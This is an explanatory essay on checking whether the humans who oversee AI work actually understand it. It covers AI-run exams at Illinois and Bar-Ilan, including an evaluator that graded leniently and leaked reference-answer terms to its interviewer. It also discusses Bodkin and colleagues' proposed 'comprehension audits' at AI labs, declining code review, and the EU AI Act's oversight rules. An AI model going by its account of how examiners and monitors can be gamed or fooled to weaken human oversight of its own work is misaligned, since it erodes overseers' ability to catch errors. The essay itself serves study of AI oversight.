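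Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, hid the AI's grades from the people who checked them. For a small course on AI at the University of Illinois, they built a typed exam with questions such as whether AI can be truly creative. Two AIs ran the exam. A hidden evaluator knew the marking criteria, graded the student after every message, and told an interviewer what to ask next. The interviewer saw only the conversation and these instructions, so that students could not coax the answers out of it. Armstrong withheld information from his examiner for a similar reason.

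Before using the exam, the researchers tested it on 11 simulated students, some of whom bluffed, changed the subject or tried to trick the examiner. An AI told to play someone who knows nothing about a famous topic may still show knowledge of it, so the researchers invented a scientific method for the exam to cover, one that no model could have read about. The final version of the exam gave every simulated student the expected grade and passed all 619 automatic checks.

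The evaluator then did much worse with real students. It gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, whereas an AI from another company that read the finished conversations gave it to only two. The model that had run the exam was also much stricter when it read a whole conversation afterwards. The leniency therefore seems to have come from grading during the conversation, when the evaluator gave too much credit for answers that its own detailed follow-up questions had drawn out.

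| Who graded the conversations | Number of conversations | Same grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live evaluator and an AI from another company | 40 | 35% | 80% |
| Two AIs that read the finished conversations | 40 | 65% | 98% |
| The two researchers | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| The same two AIs, on the researchers' sample | 10 | 70% | 90% |

The two researchers, both experienced teachers, did not agree especially well with each other either. On one conversation, their grades were two levels apart on a four-level scale. Ten conversations are too few to determine which grader is right, but this disagreement makes "agreement with humans" a vague standard.

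After this audit, Challen and Zilles added a simulated student who knows everything but volunteers nothing. The student received the top grade, which it should not have under their rules. While trying to draw out answers, the evaluator had leaked terms from the reference answers into its instructions to the interviewer. Withholding the reference answers from the interviewer had therefore not fully stopped the leak. The New York examiner may run a similar risk because it gives clues to students who get stuck, according to Fortune (2026), although separate models grade its exams from the whole transcript.

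At Bar-Ilan, no human examined the same students for comparison. Sarne and colleagues instead checked whether the exam scores correlated with other measures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On the last exercise, exam scores correlated at 0.42 with students' average grades in the rest of their degree, but practically not at all (−0.07) with the quality of the code they had submitted. Automatic tests of the code were even less informative. On one exercise, over 99% of the students who sat the exam scored at least 90 on the tests, while their exam scores ranged from 15 to 93.

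This suggests that the exam measures something about the student that the code does not reveal. Part of this could be writing skill, because students who typed more scored higher. But when the researchers controlled for answer length, the correlation with degree grades fell only to 0.35.

The AI's marking was very consistent. When it re-marked 50 of the exams five times each, 96% of the new scores were within five points of the original. But students' scores on two different exercises had a correlation of only 0.31, presumably partly because a student can understand one program better than another. Human examiners did little better in another large computing course, where scores on two five-minute oral exams had a correlation of 0.34. One short exam is probably not enough to certify an overseer, whether the examiner is a human or an AI.

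Consistent marking can also repeat the same mistake many times. Course staff supplied a faulty file for the last exercise, and the AI that judged the code took points off for it in 148 of 216 cases. The university corrected all of these after students appealed. Only five appeals challenged the exam score itself, but staff upheld all five. Most students never appealed, so nobody knows how many other exam scores were wrong.

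Results have varied widely in other trials of AI grading. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a pilot with 191 students in which AI and human scores had no significant correlation, and a study of several courses in which they agreed closely. An organisation that wants to examine its overseers would therefore have to compare its AI examiner with human experts on its own material.

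### Does passing help people catch errors?

No published study seems to have tested whether people who pass one of these exams or quizzes catch more errors afterwards. Oertel and colleagues showed that people find more planted errors in code they wrote themselves than in code from a chatbot, so knowing the code better may help. But they did not quiz anyone, and answering a few multiple-choice questions may give a reviewer far less knowledge of a program than writing it would.

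Expecting an exam might make people study the work more carefully. After their last exam, Bar-Ilan students were more inclined than before to agree that preparing for it had deepened their understanding of their code. The researchers also compared the code of students who expected an AI exam with that of students who expected only automatic tests. Both groups typically scored 100 on those tests, so the scores could not have shown a difference in quality. Students had also chosen their own lecture groups, so any difference would have been hard to interpret.

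A quiz could even do harm if it gave reviewers unearned confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test of a new display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found the agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Someone who has just passed a quiz might likewise approve a change more quickly without judging it any better.

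A software team could test fairly easily whether quizzing reviewers helps them catch errors. It could plant an error in each of a series of practice changes, quiz reviewers on a random half of the changes before they decide whether to approve them, and count the errors they catch in each half. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors without a quiz and 90% with one. By the usual statistical formula, the team would need about 200 planted errors in each half to detect that improvement reliably.

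## Should work stop when the people responsible fail the test?

Commit Comprehension Gate holds up a code change until its author passes a quiz. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed something similar for whole pieces of research at AI laboratories. In their "comprehension audit", independent experts would question the people responsible for an experiment, a dataset or a program. If nobody on the team could explain it, the lab would have to pause work on it and hold back every release that depends on it.

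The people being audited are overseers as much as researchers, because AI now does much of the work they are responsible for. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The person could do both without understanding the result. Other proposals would pause AI development when a model becomes too capable or a project uses too much computing power. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes further work depend on whether the staff understand what they are building.

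### How an audit works

The auditors work inside the lab for months and can see its code, plans and experiment records. They audit "contributions", which are any pieces of work that change the lab's products or beliefs, even if hundreds of AI agents produced them. They pick some for being important or new and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces much more code while reviewing it less. They should also pick some at random, so that the results show trends across the lab.

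The auditors prepare without telling the team. If the records already show good understanding, or the risk is low, they can drop the case and write a short report, unless the contribution was selected at random. Otherwise they notify the team, and the meeting must follow soon enough that no one has time to learn what they should already have known. The proposal does not specify how many days this allows. A team that misses the deadline faces the same restrictions as one that failed, until it attends the meeting. Armstrong's exam also relies on surprise, but his explainer knows what subject the exam will cover.

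The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors can use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. They must say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work. Nobody has to know everything, as long as someone present can answer questions about each important point.

The people responsible need a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. For the findings and the analysis of results, good familiarity is enough. They do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally knows, since nobody fully understands that.

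| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate understanding in every area examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical area, or one left by experts who have moved on | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | A serious gap in an important area, or poor understanding in general | Work and dependent releases stop, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem |

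A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

The proposal gives an invented example of a failure. A team has built a program, about 70% of it written by AI agents, that trains models with many different settings and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and gives good reasons for combining accuracy and safety results into a single score. An auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early. The lead says the program excludes it, but the program actually fills in any missing results with the median of the completed runs. A model could therefore be chosen partly on safety results it never produced, and nobody in the room knows whether this has already happened.

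Stopping seems right in this case. The team probably needs only a few days to search the records, correct the program and explain the correction. Until then, other teams may be relying on the wrong model. The program had passed all its automatic tests and someone had reviewed every change, but these checks missed the error.

A second invented case is less convincing. An engineer got a strange result on a benchmark, reran it, got a normal result and reported only that one. The engineer cannot justify omitting the first result but passes anyway, because the auditors treat the omission as an error of scientific judgment that the engineer understands. However, the engineer also wrongly claimed that the second run limited the possible damage, and under the grading rules a "meaningfully incorrect" answer about the analysis is grounds for failure. Another auditor could reasonably have failed the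 same person. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to agree on at least 90% of ratings, but the two experienced teachers who graded AI-run exams in Illinois agreed on six conversations out of ten.

### How many audits are enough?

Auditors could examine only a small share of a large lab's work. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Bodkin and colleagues use this to calculate how many audits a lab would need:

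| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits are almost certain to find at least one failure. But one failure is weak evidence of how common failures are, because even if only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time. And if all 17 teams pass, the lab can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%. Under the proposal, a failure is a reason to look more closely, and one failure doesn't justify much more than that.

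The table also assumes that auditors notice every gap and that failures are independent. If auditors noticed only 70% of the gaps, a lab with a 25% failure rate would need 24 audits instead of 17 for the same 99% chance.

Random audits are designed to detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they are poor at finding one dangerous piece of work. If a lab finished 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits would have a 1.7% chance of including any particular one. Otherwise, the auditors would catch the dangerous one only if they recognised that it was important or noticed a warning sign.

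### Are people reviewing code less carefully?

A decline in human code review is one possible warning sign. Bodkin and colleagues looked for such a decline in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, 17% of submitted changes showed traces of AI use. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code as in early 2024.

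The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The last two rows are calculated from the study's totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines in the average reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments on the average reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

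Comments per line fell by more than half, which Bodkin and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. But comments per change fell by only about a quarter, so much of the drop per line reflects changes that grew much longer. The line counts also include automatically generated files that few people would read closely. These comments are attached to specific lines, and outside the bulk accounts only 20% to 26% of accepted changes had any.

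People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, but this gap disappears when the researchers give more weight to projects with more regular contributors. Human review seems to have fallen most for the 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, from about half of their changes in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Among projects that were active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%. Much of the decline therefore comes from projects joining the sample.

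None of these figures measures understanding. A reviewer can study a change closely and have nothing to say, or leave comments on spelling and miss a serious flaw. AI reviewers may also have taken over some routine comments, and AI labs may review their private code quite differently. The data are a good reason to question some teams, as the proposal would do, but they do not show that those teams would fail.

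### Should the examiner be a person?

The auditors can use AI to explore a contribution and learn how it works, but they have to run the meeting and decide the grade from their own understanding. Bodkin and colleagues want a person to be accountable for each grade and able to defend it. They also argue that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough to replace human understanding. They cite a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

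This is a good argument against letting one AI approve another's code while people look on. It is weaker against an AI examiner, because staff would still have to understand the work to pass. The greater danger is that the examiner would share the explainer's mistakes. If the examiner had been the same model that wrote the training program, and had wrongly identified the program as excluding unfinished runs, it would have marked the team lead's answer as correct.

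Human auditors can make this mistake too if they prepare by reading an AI's summary. The proposal has a review board look for auditors who rely too heavily on AI, but it includes no method for testing them.

Human auditors are also expensive. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, not counting the auditors' training. That is about 45 hours of auditors' time per audit. At that rate, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would occupy about eight full-time auditors for three months. Each auditor would need specialist knowledge of the field, and the few organisations that do such work mostly depend on labs for access. By comparison, an AI-run exam at Bar-Ilan University cost less than two dollars in model fees.

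At such prices, a lab could examine the people behind every contribution. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 contributions would fail a proper audit. On average, 17 random audits would find fewer than one of them. Suppose instead that an AI examiner tests every team first, catches half of the 50, and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. It would flag 120 contributions, 25 of them correctly, and 17 audits drawn from that group would find three or four failures on average. Some audits would still have to be random, because nothing else would reveal what the AI examiner tends to miss.

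These error rates are invented, and the exams in Illinois showed that an AI can grade far too generously while talking to someone. But an AI examiner that only decides whom the auditors question does less harm when it is wrong than one that gives the final grade. AI can also help write the questions. Claude Fable drafted both invented cases for the proposal, including the question about runs that stop early, although a revealing question is easier to write when the writer has also made up the flaw.

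### How much understanding is enough?

The proposal builds on Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that oversight needs a minimum level of understanding. They call this the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person below it can still approve the AI's work but could not step in if something went wrong. Being above it requires three abilities, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Grigorev's evening with Terraform can illustrate them:

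- Verification is the ability to look for evidence that the AI is wrong, for example by opening the state file to see whether the command would really delete only duplicates.
- Reconstruction is the ability to work out how the parts of a task fit together without the AI's summary, such as which state file led Terraform to which resources.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when to stop, for example because the file that records the existing resources is missing.

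Lin and colleagues recommend testing people regularly without AI help. A software engineer, for example, might have to diagnose a planted bug or trace the cause of a past failure. Regular testing makes sense if understanding fades, since an engineer who passes this year might fail next year. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who rely on automation for a long time lose some of the skills they need to oversee it.

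It is less clear that there is a threshold. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls too low, but they offer no measurements of this and no way to calculate where it would happen. If oversight gets worse gradually instead, any pass mark is partly a judgment about how much risk to accept. A lab would still need a pass mark, but it could not claim that everyone who passed could oversee the work safely.

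They also do not insist that work stop when people fail the test. An organisation could instead redesign how people work with the AI, narrow the person's role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone who does understand. These options are sensible for a hospital or a software company that has other experts. They are less useful for a lab where an AI did the work and nobody else has studied it. Someone there has to learn how it works, and pausing gives them time to learn.

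### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act does not go as far as either proposal. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers "are enabled" to understand what the systems can and cannot do, interpret the output correctly, stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much, and override or stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a test for overseers to pass.

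Article 14 is also mainly about understanding the system rather than a particular piece of its work, such as the command that Grigorev let run.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways regulators could check compliance. They could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, or they could study whether overseers notice and correct a system's errors. An overseer could satisfy every item on the checklist and still fail a comprehension check. The studies would show more, but each kind of system would need its own.

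These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendments that set these dates also relaxed a separate duty to train staff. Companies now have to support their employees' knowledge of AI instead of ensuring it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

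The EU AI Act may not apply at all to AI research inside a lab. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers systems that a company uses only internally. Pistillo thinks it generally does, except for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A lab could try to use that exception for the work that comprehension audits are meant to cover.

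### Cramming, blame and competition

A team that expects an audit could hurriedly study its code or have an AI drill its members on likely questions. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unscripted follow-up questions and the ban on AI-generated answers to prevent this. These measures should catch people who have memorised a few answers, as the question about unfinished runs did. It will be harder to tell whether someone understood the work when they approved it or learned it last week. Auditors will look at notes and decision records from the time, but an AI can also write convincing notes. An honest engineer may also have forgotten much of a program they understood when they approved it.

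If the threat of an audit makes a team cram and learn how its program works, the lab is still safer than before, although the team learned too late to inform the original decision. Bodkin and colleagues hope for a similar effect and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more carefully.

Another objection is that audits could turn engineers into scapegoats for systems they cannot control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns more generally that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Under the proposal, the whole team shares responsibility, a senior executive must make sure a failure is corrected, and a poor answer may not count against anyone in a performance review. The last promise would be hard to keep, because managers receive the audit report and everyone will know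 whose answer delayed the release. As a further safeguard, Lin and colleagues suggest holding managers responsible if they set a pace of work that makes understanding impossible.

Competition may be the hardest problem, because a lab that pauses after a failed audit loses time to rivals that never held one. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Bodkin and colleagues reply that lab leaders also have reasons to want audits, since they do not want to lose track of what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but not to let them test the staff.

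The proposal leaves enforcement to the lab's own research and engineering leaders, and the auditors only monitor whether they comply. Those leaders would also be under the most pressure to release on time. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the best protection would be a legal requirement on every competing lab, with auditors the labs did not choose.

No lab has reported trying a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, in which the lab would not have to stop any work after a failure. They admit that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. The lab could find out by secretly including a few volunteers who had spent only an hour with the code they claimed to have written. If these volunteers passed, the audits would be too easy.
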